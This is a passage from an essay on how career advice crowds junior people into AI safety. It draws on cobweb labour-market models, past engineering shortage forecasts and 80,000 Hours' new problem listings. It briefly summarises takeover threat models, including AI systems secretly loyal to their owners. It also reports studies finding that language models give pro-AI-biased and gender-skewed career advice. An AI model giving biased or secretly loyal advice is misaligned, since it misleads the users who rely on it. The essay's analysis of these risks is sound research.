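- Expected earnings cover the whole career, with less weight on later years.

Counting all engineers makes the model more realistic than the imaginary country above, because one year's graduates are a small part of a large profession and can't change its pay much. Ryoo and Rosen fitted the model to American data on employment, enrolments and research spending. They tested whether students respond to future pay, past pay, both, or only current pay, which is the cobweb assumption, and concluded that students look ahead. Enrolments were highly sensitive to career prospects. Students were also less likely to start engineering when many others were already studying it, as if they had taken that future competition into account. Majumdar and Shimmotsu, in *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*,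 applied the same framework to Canadian scientists and engineers and found support for it.

The two theories are hard to tell apart using data. In *Cobweb versus rational expectations models*, a cobweb model fitted the data almost as well as a forward-looking one, but the two behaved very differently in simulations. Entry can also cycle when workers look ahead. *Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations* describes a market in which the number of entrants can rise and fall even though workers forecast pay correctly and can change occupation freely.

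Economists who discussed Ryoo and Rosen's work at a National Academies workshop doubted that it would apply to PhDs. Doctorates take much longer than a first degree, and turning points in demand show up in the data only years after they happen. Students who overrate their own ability may also keep entering a field when they know the typical researcher in it does badly. All three objections apply to AI safety, where turning points are harder to see because nobody keeps official statistics on the field.

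### The shortage that never came

Students in these studies reacted mainly to pay and prospects. In the late 1980s, Americans also heard a forecast from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's research and science education, that the United States would be short of about 675,000 scientists and engineers over two decades (Mervis, 1991, *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*). Peter House, an NSF policy analyst, had been working on the studies behind this figure since 1985.

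Other leaders of American science repeated the warning. In *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage Of Scientists*, Atkinson, then president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, said the NSF's estimate of a shortage of almost 400,000 in 2000 might be too low. He wanted the government to respond with new programmes.

Much of the argument rested on a 34-page unpublished paper from 1989. In *Analysts Debunk Idea Of Scientist Shortage, Citing Defects In Current Economic Models*, Mervis quotes House as saying his team began with the falling number of college-age Americans. But the number of young people is a poor guide to how many scientists employers will want, how many people will move in from other fields or countries, or even how many will study science. Syverson's thesis, finished a year before the paper, had found no significant link between population trends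 and first-year engineering enrolments. In 1985, Congress's technology advisers had also concluded that career choices and market forces mattered more than population.

The predicted shortage of engineers did not arrive. *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1994) reports that a panel of experts called the study "seriously flawed" and said many fields had a surplus of trained workers. A congressional committee investigated whether political considerations had influenced the forecast. The NSF paid for science education, so a shortage would have strengthened the case for its budget.

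It is much harder to say whether the forecast caused the surplus. The timing fits, since someone who began a six-year doctorate in 1989 would have finished in 1995. Orzel, in *Science21*, describes a talk in which the historian David Kaiser dated collapses in the physics job market to the early 1970s and the mid-1990s. But Kaiser linked the boom before the second collapse to the military build-up under President Reagan, when physicists worked hard to increase their numbers. The surplus might have come without the forecast, and it is unknown how many students enrolled because of it.

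Petroleum engineering offers another comparison between published advice and what students did. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, 2018) looks at the field's forecasts in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' official career guide. From 2002 until the 2008 edition, the guide predicted that employment would decline. But around 2002, vacancies began to exceed graduates because engineers from the 1970s boom were retiring. Degrees rose from 252 in 2003 to 1,383 in 2015. Students seem to have followed pay and vacancies despite the forecast, although the 2002 guide did add that individual applicants should have good opportunities.

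The guide was again slow to reflect the change when employment fell. Its 2014–15 edition predicted 26% growth in the ten years from 2012, but employment fell from 38,500 in 2012 to 35,100 in 2014. The next edition predicted 10% growth. Somebody who enrolled in 2012 would have graduated into this weaker market.

Lynn and colleagues take the case as evidence that students respond to demand without special programmes to increase their numbers. They argue that training too many engineers wastes young people's time and may put off later generations, which could create a real shortage. This would be a cobweb cycle driven by reputation instead of pay.

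Ryoo and Rosen similarly argue against subsidies that build technical talent ahead of demand, unless policymakers know more about the future than the people in the market. Funders of AI safety fellowships provide this kind of subsidy. They may meet that condition better than a government would, because those who also pay for research jobs decide part of the future demand. But they can't know how many people the AI companies will hire.

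### When the signal isn't pay

In a cobweb cycle, a fall in pay eventually turns new entrants away. Pay probably attracts some people to safety jobs at AI companies, but many entrants respond to a problem ranking, a podcast or a claim that the field needs people, and these can stay the same however many people arrive.

Suppose that employers in the imaginary country pay a fixed salary of 60 and want to hire 80 engineers each period at that salary, while an article about a shortage persuades 100 people to train each period. In the first period, 20 of them find no job. If half of those try again, 110 people compete for the next 80 jobs. The number of applicants levels off at 120 per period, and a third of them find no job. The surplus then holds steady, with no cycle, until the article changes or people stop believing it.

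Some correction does happen in AI safety. MATS publishes its acceptance rates, frustrated applicants write about their experience, and 80,000 Hours has changed the order of its recommended roles. But these corrections come late, and readers are slow to act on them. This delay turns a steady surplus into a cycle, because people keep arriving after the shortage has ended and then stay away after the surplus has cleared.

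A fellowship takes weeks or months, while a doctorate can take six years. People who switch careers with skills they already have could shorten the delay further. A National Academies appendix describes a similar effect from immigration, which since 1990 has let the number of engineers in the United States adjust within about a year, so that cycles are faster and pay moves less. An insurance pricer like Tomasz could have the same effect in AI safety if employers accept people who have never worked in the field.

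Demand for people trained in AI safety depends on a small number of funders and companies, so it can change quickly. American biomedical research had a similar change when the National Institutes of Health expanded its budget from 1998 to 2003. A student who began a six-year doctorate in 2003 would have finished in 2009, with no assurance that the growth would last that long.

Grants can also create places for trainees without creating jobs for them afterwards. The National Academies workshop noted that research grants increase demand for graduate students to staff the projects, whether or not more PhDs are needed. Fellowship grants can have the same effect, since a programme with money for 100 fellows will try to recruit that many.

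The surplus may then be hard to see. According to the workshop's summary, more than 80% of new PhDs in the biological sciences went on to temporary postdoctoral posts, where people can wait for a permanent job. People in AI safety can wait in a second or third fellowship in the same way, and a count of everyone working in the field would include them.

The skills that employers want may also change during training. If hiring managers are right that AI will reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 would finish after demand had fallen, while a fellow could react within months. Petroleum engineers faced a milder version of this problem when companies turned to shale and wanted different skills. A field can be short of people with the skills it now needs even when it has too many people trained in older ones.

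Unlike in engineering, some of today's junior researchers will become the supervisors that the field lacks, which could reduce a surplus. If 20 of every 100 people hired now can each supervise three others in five years, they will create room for 60 more. The effect is slow, and people who leave the field after failing to find a job contribute nothing to it.

### The record since 2022

A full cobweb cycle, one period up and one down, lasts twice the delay between signal and entry. That would be about four years for people who enter after two years, and about twelve for people who take a six-year doctorate. The AI safety figures run from 2022 to 2026, so they cover at most one full cycle for the first group and a third of one for the second.

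Those figures don't look like a bust. The estimated number of full-time staff almost tripled between 2022 and 2025. MATS's acceptance rate fell sharply after 2022 and rose slightly in 2026. That rise is weak evidence that interest has started to fall, because it is small, covers only one year, and came while MATS was adding places.

Job board data give no sign that public vacancies grew as fast as the field or its fellowships. The 80,000 Hours board listed 105 AI roles a month in 2024. At that rate, it would have listed about 3,800 in the three years to March 2026, or about 4,200 if postings had grown by 40% a year, like the field. The separate analysis of the board's data counted 3,654, though the two counts may define AI roles differently.

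Funding had one large shock, in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders financed it. The fund had supported work on AI safety and other long-term risks, and any organisation that had hired because of its grants had to find other money. The headcount estimates are too far apart to show whether hiring dipped in 2023, but the field was much larger by 2025.

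The evidence therefore fits a growing field with a surplus of junior researchers better than it fits a cycle, though the record is too short to rule out a cycle. The surplus could end without a bust. Suppose the field keeps growing by 40% a year and programmes keep producing 2,000 or more fellows a year. If the field had 3,000 people in late 2025, it would be adding more than 2,000 people a year by 2028. If it had 1,100, that would take until 2031. The surplus could last much longer if fellowships keep expanding.

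Growth also explains part of the shortage of senior people. A field that grew from 400 to 1,100 people in three years can have at most 400 people, or 36%, with more than three years' experience in it. According to Syverson, the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron, writing about engineers in 1959, argued that shortages are a normal part of any period of rising demand, because salaries and training take time to catch up. On this view, a shortage of supervisors doesn't prove that the field has been advising people badly, nor is it a reason to expect the shortage to last.

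Slower growth would ease that shortage but hurt newcomers badly. Suppose a field has 1,100 people and 10% leave each year. If the field grows by 40%, it needs about 550 new people, 440 for new posts and 110 to replace leavers. If growth slows to 10%, it needs only 220. Openings fall by 60% even though the field is still growing, so people who started a doctorate during the boom would finish with far fewer jobs to apply for.

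The most useful evidence would be the share of each year's fellows who have a paid AI safety job twelve months later, with further fellowships counted separately. If that share falls, applications drop a couple of years later, and employers then struggle to fill junior posts, the field is in a cobweb cycle. If the share stays low and applications don't drop, the field has a steady surplus of entrants. If the share holds up as the number of fellows rises, the field is absorbing them. MATS already reports how many of its earlier fellows went on to work on AI safety, so reporting the same measure for later cohorts would be a start.

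Programmes could also ask applicants how likely they think they are to have an AI safety job a year after finishing. If applicants put their chances at 60% on average but only 30% get such jobs, they are misjudging their prospects, as participants in the National Academies workshop suspected PhD students do. If their expectations fall when programmes announce more places, they are taking into account the people ahead of them in the pipeline, as Ryoo and Rosen's engineering students did.

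A sudden cut by a large funder would be a stricter test. Forward-looking entrants would stop applying for fellowships as soon as they heard the news, whereas entrants in a cobweb cycle, who judge their prospects by how recent fellows fared, would keep applying until they saw a group of fellows fail to find work.

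## What happens when a new problem such as digital minds or power concentration is listed?

Even a small number of readers can crowd a field of thirty people if they join it. Since 2024, 80,000 Hours has published several articles about very small fields. Two of these fields, power concentration and digital minds, had only a few dozen people each. The staff moved power concentration almost to the top of their list and kept digital minds among the emerging problems.

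### Power concentration

Power concentration here means a small group using AI to gain huge and unchecked power over everyone else. 80,000 Hours used to cover the subject as "stable totalitarianism", one of its emerging problems. In April 2025 it published a short article with a narrower focus, *AI-enabled power grabs*, which describes three ways to seize control. The leaders of an AI company could sell systems secretly loyal to them. An officer could stage a coup with automated weapons instead of soldiers who might refuse orders. A politician in office could use AI surveillance to shut down the opposition.

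On 26 June 2025 80,000 Hours put this article near the top of the list, in place of the entry on totalitarianism. The staff wrote that because so few people worked on power grabs, it might be even more important to consider working on them than on their top problem, AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize control. But they added that power grabs might turn out to be less pressing as more people looked into them, or might add little danger if people dealt with the other problems on the list. The staff were unsure whether the problem was as big as it looked and thought newcomers might find out, which is a different concern from diminishing returns.

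In December 2025, *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) replaced the short article with a much longer one. It treats deliberate power grabs as only one of three routes to concentrated power. The second is economic. For example, if AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed. The third is what Hadshar calls epistemic interference, in which people can no longer understand what is happening and organise against it, perhaps because they all rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them.

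By January 2026 power concentration was second on 80,000 Hours' list. Staff rate it "highest priority", although they label the research behind the article on it "exploratory". 80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working on the problem, and even fewer doing so full time. It names six organisations that have done relevant research or are interested, including Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which mainly do other AI safety work. As of September 2025 it knew of only one public grant programme, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, $4 million would fund about 27 researchers for one year.

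The advice is much more cautious than the rank suggests. The article warns that there "certainly aren't many jobs" and tells most readers to keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly for now. One of the staff's reasons is that clumsy efforts could backfire. Publicising how a small group could take over might give somebody ideas or start a race to seize power. Stronger government control of AI companies might prevent a takeover by a chief executive but make one by officials easier. The article tells only people who are well placed to help that working on the problem is probably their best option.

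For most readers, then, the listing is meant to change how they do other work, without requiring them to enter the new field. If Tomasz, the insurance pricer, helped design liability rules for AI, he might check whether the rules would drive small developers out of business and leave two or three large ones in charge.

### Digital minds

Digital minds are AI systems that share important features with animal minds, and some might one day have experiences that matter morally, such as pleasure or pain. In September 2024, 80,000 Hours published *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, by Cody Fenwick. He worries that people might ignore the suffering of huge numbers of AI systems, or might wrongly believe that the systems can suffer and give up safety measures that humans need. He cites a 2020 survey of more than 1,000 philosophers, in which about 4% accepted or leaned towards the view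 that some AI systems were already conscious, and nearly 40% were inclined to think that some future systems would be.

Fenwick estimated that in early 2024 perhaps a few dozen people were working on the most important questions about digital minds, with little dedicated funding. Many more scholars studied consciousness without focusing on those questions. A field of a few dozen people would take more newcomers to crowd than the field of five assumed above.

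In *Is understanding the moral status of digital minds a pressing world problem?* (2024), Fenwick explained that the staff did not rank the issue among their top problems because no full field was devoted to it. Introducing the audio version, Bella Forristal said that the nature of emerging problems is less clear than that of problems like AI safety, their solutions are less developed, and few roles are often available.

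Most of this is also true of power concentration, and the digital minds article is the better researched of the two, as the staff label it "in-depth". Field size and job numbers therefore can't explain why power concentration is second on the list while digital minds is still emerging. A likelier reason is that power concentration has more in common with the staff's top problem. Audits for hidden goals in AI systems could catch both a system that seeks power for itself and one that a company has made loyal to its owner, so people trained in AI safety can work on either problem.

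Fenwick was also unsure how much people would achieve by working on digital minds. He thought the problem might be similar in scale to factory farming, or to the risk of human extinction if today's choices had lasting effects. But he put the chance that the benefits of this work would last for thousands of years at no more than one in 1,000.

Fenwick's article advises newcomers to spend several years reading, assisting researchers and getting experience with machine learning, and perhaps to take an advanced degree. It suggests that many would do best to start in AI safety or governance and move into the field later. People suited to well-paid jobs might help most by donating, since the field had few major funders, if any. Fenwick was wary of readers becoming advocates for AI systems because he thought the field needed to find answers before building a movement.

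The field has visibly grown since. In October 2024, the philosopher Robert Long launched Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the wellbeing of AI systems. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, three funders then set up the Digital Sentience Consortium, which pays for research fellowships, projects on law and governance, and fellowships for people who want to move into the field full time. Researchers held a workshop for about 30 leading thinkers and a conference in Berkeley. By early 2026, three training programmes, including MATS and SPAR, offered fellowships or mentoring on digital sentience, according to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*.

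Spending on digital minds is still modest. Davis, who runs the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated that the team responsible for its digital minds work, which also covers other subjects, would spend $825,000 in 2025. He wanted another $130,000 to study the policy and social effects of digital consciousness. When Fenwick wrote, he knew of only a few vacancies, and the clearest example of a dedicated post was at Anthropic. There is no newer count of people in the field, so it is unclear how many the new fellowships have added.

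### Did readers follow the listings?

Little of this growth can be confidently credited to 80,000 Hours. Eleos AI started a month after the article came out, which is too soon for the article to have prompted it. The press also discussed AI consciousness more in 2025, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published an essay arguing that companies should not build AI to be a person. A philosopher who joined the field that year might have read Fenwick or Suleyman, or seen that someone was offering to pay for the work.

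The three funders probably mattered most. In 2024 readers could learn about the problem from the article, but there were hardly any places for them until the funders paid for fellowships. The article may still have affected who applied, and *Digital Minds in 2025* includes an 80,000 Hours podcast episode among the year's notable discussions of the subject. The organisers could check whether it did by asking applicants where they first heard of the field and when they decided to enter it.

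The effect of listing power concentration is even harder to isolate, because a few people did several of these jobs at once. Rose Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, the Oxford group that advises 80,000 Hours on its ranking. She co-wrote a paper on AI-enabled coups with two others, and the short article of April 2025 drew largely on it. She then wrote the longer article, and 80,000 Hours interviewed her about it on its podcast. Forethought also runs the form on which readers can say they want to work on the problem. A newcomer might have come across the paper, the article, the interview and the form within a month, and each would look like the reason they took up the problem.

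There is no public sign yet that many people have entered. The long article now links to a later interview, so the count of a few dozen may be more recent than December. But the staff gave no headcount when they moved the problem up the list in June 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

Forethought could provide better evidence from the responses to its form. If responses jumped after 12 December 2025, when the long article appeared in 80,000 Hours's audio feed, but not after the coups paper came out, the listing probably brought in people the research had not reached. Even a jump in responses would only measure interest. The people who run the form don't reply to everyone, though they can sometimes help with money or mentoring.

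### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment, a third new entry, followed much the same course. It is the idea that people could lose control of the future even if AI systems did what they were told. Companies and governments would hand over one decision after another to AI because competitors who did so were winning, until human wishes no longer had much effect. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors set this out in a paper in early 2025, and 80,000 Hours (2025) published a short profile based on it on 4 April.

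80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* profile gives no headcount and calls the best interventions unclear. It recommends more research and names four organisations where people might do it: Kulveit's group, Forethought, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving. It directs job seekers to general openings in AI safety and policy.

| | Power concentration | Digital minds | Gradual disempowerment |
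|---|---|---|---|
| Article published | April 2025, rewritten in December | September 2024 | April 2025 |
| Place on the list in 2026 | Second | Emerging | Emerging |
| People in the field | A few dozen, fewer full time | A few dozen in 2024 | No count |
| Dedicated public funding | One $4 million programme | Fellowships and grants from three funders | None named in the profile |
| Vacancies | Very few | Very few | General AI safety jobs |
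| Advice to most readers | Keep the risk in mind | Study, or start in AI safety | Do research |

In all three cases the staff wrote about a field with hardly any jobs, and in two they did so soon after a research paper came out. The entries also overlap. Hadshar's economic route to concentrated power closely resembles gradual disempowerment, except that a few humans are still in charge at the end. Both entries list Forethought as a relevant organisation, so someone who chooses the emerging entry to avoid the crowd at the second-ranked problem could end up contacting the same people.

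*Gradual Disempowerment*, a list of concrete research projects by Raymond Douglas, gave newcomers more to start on. But the field was unsettled. In the discussion under the list, one commenter wanted people to build AI that works alongside humans, and another replied that this would at best delay full automation a little.

### Why list a problem early?

Listing a new problem might draw people away from the crowded top-ranked one. Someone MATS turned down for alignment research might do more good in a field of thirty people. The new problems also suit people without machine learning skills, such as philosophers and neuroscientists for digital minds, or historians and sociologists for gradual disempowerment.

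The advice in the profiles weakens this argument. Fenwick wrote that much, and perhaps most, of the most important work on digital minds is technical, and that AI safety may be the best place to start. A reader who takes this advice applies to the same programs as other people entering AI safety, perhaps including MATS, which now covers digital sentience too. Most readers of the power concentration article are told not to enter that field for now. The listings probably do more to spread out philosophers and social scientists than computer science graduates, who make up most of the applicants.

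Early entrants can also find out whether a problem deserves attention, which was one of the hopes for power concentration. Under Hadshar's announcement, *New 80k problem profile*, one reader doubted that power concentration did, arguing that people soon run out of selfish uses for enormous wealth, so even a tiny ruling group would spend most of it on things that are good for others. Hadshar's article had already partly answered this, arguing that people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits and might want to cause harm. Thirty people can't settle this question quickly, but ten more could improve the arguments on both sides.

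Fenwick compares the study of digital minds with the early days of AI safety, when nobody knew which research would succeed or even whether the problem made sense. He says that people knew much more about the right questions in 2024 than in 2014 because some had started early, and that several of those early starters now lead the field. But he picked a field that grew, and a fair test would include the subjects that enthusiasts took up in 2014 and later dropped. People who have built a career on a problem may also be slow to report that it matters less than they thought. Short grants reduce this risk because it is easier to give up a question after six months than after six years.

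Fenwick also considered the objection that digital minds may attract enough people without help from advisers. As AI systems become more common, more people may take an interest in how they are treated, and more advanced systems might help answer the difficult questions. He replied that factory farming had spread without much concern for the animals. He added that AI systems might make false pleas for themselves, or their makers might train them not to plead at all, and that experts who had prepared for years would be better able to judge. Three funders arrived within about a year, which suggests that the field would have grown anyway. But people who started reading about digital minds in 2024 could be supervising the new fellows, and the money might have been harder to use without them.

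### Why wait?

With so few jobs, people who follow a new listing may not find one, though in a field this new a grant can take the place of a job. Under Hadshar's announcement, a Coefficient Giving staff member offered a partial solution by inviting people with plans in the area to apply for funding to change careers. The staff member thought that power concentration was at least as serious as AI takeover, and hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on it by 2027.

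Growth on that scale would need far more money than the one public programme provides. If a field of 30 people grew tenfold, its 300 people would cost $45 million a year at $150,000 each. Each of the original 30 would also have to supervise nine newcomers, but established AI safety organisations say a senior researcher can mentor only a few. If everyone, including the previous year's newcomers, could train three people a year, the field would still take almost two years to reach 300.

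The same commenter expected it to be "rough going for the first 50 people" and called for pioneers. People who can define their own research questions will cope with this better than people who need a teacher, but a ranked list reaches both. Fenwick's article names about eight researchers whom newcomers might contact. If one in every 1,000 subscribers to the 80,000 Hours newsletter at the end of 2024 had written to one of them, each would have received about 70 messages. Advisers can use calls to pick out the few people worth introducing, so calls are a better way than articles to fill a field this small.

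80,000 Hours' article on using AI to improve society's decisions, another emerging entry, gives better guidance on numbers. It suggests that a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people should work on this first, and that they could make it easier for more to follow if the field proves promising. Readers learn that the staff don't want thousands of people at first, but still can't see how many others have already decided to enter the field.

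Early articles can also fix a field's ideas before anyone has tested them. In April 2025 the staff described power grabs, and by December the subject also included economic forces and the loss of reliable information. Someone who had planned a career around preventing coups would have prepared for only one of three routes to concentrated power. Hadshar knew her own version was provisional. She called it a "waymarker", listed four disagreements among people working on the risk, and said she had found surprisingly little analysis of epistemic interference, although it might be extremely important.

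According to *New 80k problem profile*, one reader objected that the article did not mention a ban on superintelligent AI, his preferred solution. Another said it left out what he thought was the most important economic argument, that AI would make very large organisations much more efficient. Hadshar admitted that she had not known of this argument, but she doubted that it was the most important one. The staff rewrote the entry within eight months, which suggests that the framing on the website can change. It may be harder to change among people who read only the first version, and in the terms of grants that funders based on it.

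Finally, listing a problem can make a guess about it look like a finding. The list introduces digital minds with the line that they "may soon outnumber humans". *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2025) suggests that hundreds of millions could exist by 2050, less than an eighth of today's human population. That estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction, so the line might prove true, but the paper's central figure doesn't support it.

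80,000 Hours warns its readers about this. Fenwick wrote that anyone who finds the subject strange should pay attention to that reaction and not just defer to the staff. But the list also reaches people who don't see this warning. In January 2026, Small Wars Journal (2026), an online magazine about irregular warfare, reprinted the ranking, with power concentration second and the emerging problems fourth as a group. It kept the staff's remark that there are many reasonable ways to disagree, but it also told readers that every entry came with job listings and was updated daily. Readers of that version would not learn that power concentration had only a few dozen people working on it and almost no jobs.

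## Can advisers reduce crowding instead of adding to it?

Everyone who reads an article gets the same advice, but an adviser can change hers if she knows where earlier readers went. Some remedies for crowding are meant to give advisers this information. Headhunters don't need it because they start with a job and look for someone to fill it.

### One-to-one calls

In September 2023, Hoskin and other 80,000 Hours advisers answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum about how their calls work. The adviser first asks questions to fill gaps in what the person has written about themselves, then suggests next steps, such as a low-effort way to test a career, something to read or somebody to meet. Each person takes about 2.25 hours, including preparation, introductions and follow-up emails, and a full-time adviser holds about 400 calls a year.

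The advisers wrote that people often differ more in personal fit than problems differ in importance. 80,000 Hours said in a 2026 job advert that it expects advisers to judge each caller's comparative advantage, meaning the work they are best placed to do given what others can do, and to push back during the call.

The advisers sometimes steer people away from AI safety. They explore other options with people who have burnt out in the field. They discuss further study, a job in industry or a different problem with people who have applied to many AI safety organisations without success. For people who try technical research without making progress, one adviser suggested governance, support roles or earning money to give away. The advisers also said that the shortage of mentors was much less of an obstacle for people who came through a PhD or a software job than for those who relied on fellowships.

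But the advisers were more likely to point people towards AI safety than away from it, and could not say how often they did either. One reader had heard that the calls "just tell everyone to go into AI safety" and asked for figures to refute this. The advisers had none, and replied that 97% of one adviser's callers had found the call at least somewhat useful. That is no evidence about crowding, since many callers could find the same suggestion useful. 80,000 Hours recorded most calls, with permission, so staff could easily find out by comparing the plan each caller arrived with and the one they left with.

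The way 80,000 Hours selects people for advising calls also limits how much the calls can reduce crowding. *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* asks for people interested in the organisation's listed problems, "especially mitigating risks from AI". An automated system reviews applications first, using criteria that staff drew from more than 20,000 earlier decisions, and sometimes its decision is final. People whose best option is outside AI are therefore less likely to get a call that could help them see that.

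Advisers are also limited by how many people they can talk to. 80,000 Hours held 1,317 calls in 2024, about one for every 5,000 visits to its website. At 400 calls per adviser a year, it would need about 24 advisers to talk to everyone who applied that year, and about 1,400 to talk to every newsletter subscriber. It had four at the end of 2025 and was hiring up to three more in spring 2026. Twenty extra advisers in London would cost about £2.3 million a year in salaries, roughly what 80,000 Hours used to spend on marketing, though finding that many good advisers might be harder than paying them.

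### The AI adviser

In 2023 the advisers rejected the idea of a chatbot. They thought it could damage their reputation by giving bad advice, and that anyone who wanted one could ask ChatGPT to act as a career adviser. By the end of 2025 they were testing one, and by September 2026 anybody could use it without applying. Addison, Luca and colleagues (2026), in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*, explain that the chatbot runs on Claude Fable, an ordinary commercial model from Anthropic. It can search the job board, remember earlier conversations and send emails about deadlines.

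80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice* tells users that the adviser is "trained on our research". Addison and colleagues say they have not trained the model. The organisation's articles were already in Anthropic's training data, and the adviser has instructions to search for newer details. Much of the advice would therefore be available from the same model elsewhere. 80,000 Hours mainly adds context and testing. In one test, the developers check that the adviser doesn't encourage simulated users to pursue a job that they correctly say is too much of a stretch for them. This could prevent some hopeless applications.

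Users gave the adviser an average of 6.0 out of 7 in 911 ratings. It asks for a rating only after its fourth message, so the average leaves out people who quit sooner. Addison and colleagues say the adviser will help someone find a job in animal welfare if asked, but will bring up AI safety with someone who asks which problem to work on.

Unlike a human adviser, the AI adviser can talk to everybody, and it could count where it has sent them. If it had suggested the same fellowship to 300 people in a week, it could suggest something else to the next person who would do equally well elsewhere. The announcement doesn't describe such a feature. Without it, thousands of people with similar CVs may get similar advice, followed by emails reminding them of the same deadlines.

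The underlying model could also favour some careers. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked lists of careers, courses, investments and business ideas. None of the questions was about AI, but 61% of the career lists included an AI option. Across all four kinds of advice, AI usually came first when it appeared, though less reliably for careers. Because there is no correct number of times to recommend AI, they also tested for bias using salaries, which can be compared with real data. When they changed only the job title in a description to an AI-related one, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%, while real salaries for the matched AI jobs were only 2.7% higher. They did not test the 80,000 Hours adviser, and most AI jobs have nothing to do with safety. But a model that overrates AI careers is a poor check on an organisation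 that already ranks AI first.

Personalising advice can also spread people out for bad reasons. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports that models gave otherwise identical men and women different advice about which employment terms to prioritise. Most of the differences were small and each answer looked reasonable on its own, so users who saw only their own advice could not notice the pattern.

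### Starting from the vacancy

Headhunting adds candidates only where an employer wants one. According to De Santis, a hiring manager describes the person they need, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people, and a headhunter refines the list. Someone like Tomasz, the insurance pricer, spends no time on the process unless an employer writes to him. In late 2025 the headhunting team moved its effort from fully automated searches to ones that a person runs with AI tools, because 80,000 Hours thought a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones.

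The main weakness is the database. As of August 2026, roughly half the people hired for these roles had never been in it, and De Santis calls its breadth and quality the team's biggest constraint. Some of the other half may have applied directly, so the headhunters can't take credit for all of those hires. 80,000 Hours planned to hire someone to widen the database, partly through partnerships with fellowships, but those partnerships would add people whom employers in the field can already find. Engineers, civil servants and managers who have never heard of AI safety would relieve the shortages more, but they are less likely to have submitted their details.

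Headhunting could also cause crowding around a small group of candidates. In the last quarter of 2025, employers contacted 647 people they had not known of until the headhunters suggested them. The service has helped place only about 40 people since the start of that year, so few of those approaches can have led to a job. If the searches keep finding the same strong candidates, several employers will compete for them while other people in the database hear nothing. 80,000 Hours could check for this by counting how many different people appear on the headhunters' lists.

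### Publishing numbers

Even advisers can misjudge how hard it is to get a technical AI safety role. One admitted in 2023 that they had been too optimistic about acceptance rates until a colleague pointed this out. People reading their advice have less information, and only some programmes, such as MATS, publish their acceptance rates.

The figures for how many people work on each problem leave out people still in training. In the discussion under 80,000 Hours' *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a reader asked why only 300 people worked on AI safety after years of attention. The reply explained that the count excluded people who were still building their skills. That is a sensible way to measure current work, but newcomers will compete with the people in training. If a field has 1,000 staff and another 1,000 people will join within two years, then with logarithmic returns the next person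 to arrive after them adds half as much as the published count implies. Listing a rough estimate of the number in training beside the current count would be more useful than leaving them out.

Publishing a low acceptance rate may put off modest people who would have done well, while overconfident ones apply regardless. Separate rates for people with different backgrounds would mislead less, and MATS already has the data to give them for, say, software engineers and recent graduates.

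### Target numbers and regular revisions

80,000 Hours has suggested how a whole community might divide itself among problems, but its main list only ranks them. The list could also state gaps, for example that a field has 30 people and could use 30 more over the next two years. Readers could then distinguish a small problem that urgently needs a few people from a large one that can absorb hundreds.

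Nobody knows the right targets, and readers can all respond to the same gap. If one in 5,000 newsletter subscribers decided to fill it, more than 110 people would arrive for 30 places. Advisers would have to update the number of open places as people committed, perhaps by keeping a register. An AI adviser could also split its suggestions. If one of two problems needed a quarter of the people equally suited to both, the adviser could suggest that problem first to one in four of them, chosen at random, and explain why. Some users would dislike an answer that depended partly on chance, but those equally suited to both problems would lose nothing.

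If the list had a fixed revision date, readers would at least know how old the judgement is. When 80,000 Hours changed its list in June 2025, it expected to change its mind again, "possibly quite a lot", but did not say when. Readers who all switch at once will crowd the new area, so staff could update the headcounts every six months but change the order only for large differences.

### Fewer or shorter applications

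Advisers tell people to apply widely, which is good advice for one person but adds to congestion when everybody follows it. In 2023 one adviser suggested that people should conclude little until ten employers had rejected them without an interview. Another said in a talk, *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, that most people don't apply for enough jobs and that some organisations struggle to find any good candidate. But if 1,000 people each send ten applications instead of five to the same 100 posts, employers read 5,000 more applications and still hire at most 100 people. The only gains are better matches and filling posts that would otherwise have stayed empty.

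A cap on applications per person would stop this race. Applicants to British universities, for example, can usually choose no more than five courses. If 1,000 people would each apply to the same ten fellowships, a cap of three would cut the total from 10,000 applications to 3,000. At four hours per application, applicants would save 28,000 hours, and the programmes could read the remaining applications more carefully.

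The programmes would need a shared system to enforce the cap, but each gains from having more applicants to choose from. Applicants would also need better information, because three poor choices would leave them without a place. If most people chose the famous programmes, smaller ones might not fill their places.

Shorter forms are easier to arrange. 80,000 Hours cut its own application for advice to about ten minutes. It also uses the automated review because it gets so many applications. If a form takes half as long and twice as many people fill it in, applicants spend the same total time and staff have twice as many forms to read. A short first form followed by a longer one for a small group works better, if the short form separates strong applicants from weak ones.

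### Why a better shared source can make a group worse off

A second adviser reduces crowding only if its advice differs from the first's. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows why such differences can matter even when a shared source is better than separate ones. In its model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own private ranking or a more accurate one that both can see.

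The same reasoning applies to two graduates choosing among three posts worth 10, 6 and 0, each with room for one person. Suppose a graduate's own judgement puts the best post first 57% of the time and a shared list does so 60% of the time. The next table gives the average value each graduate can expect under the Mallows model, one of the error models in the paper. Each pair of posts in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for private judgement and 0.46 for the list.

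| | The other graduate uses private judgement | The other graduate uses the shared list |
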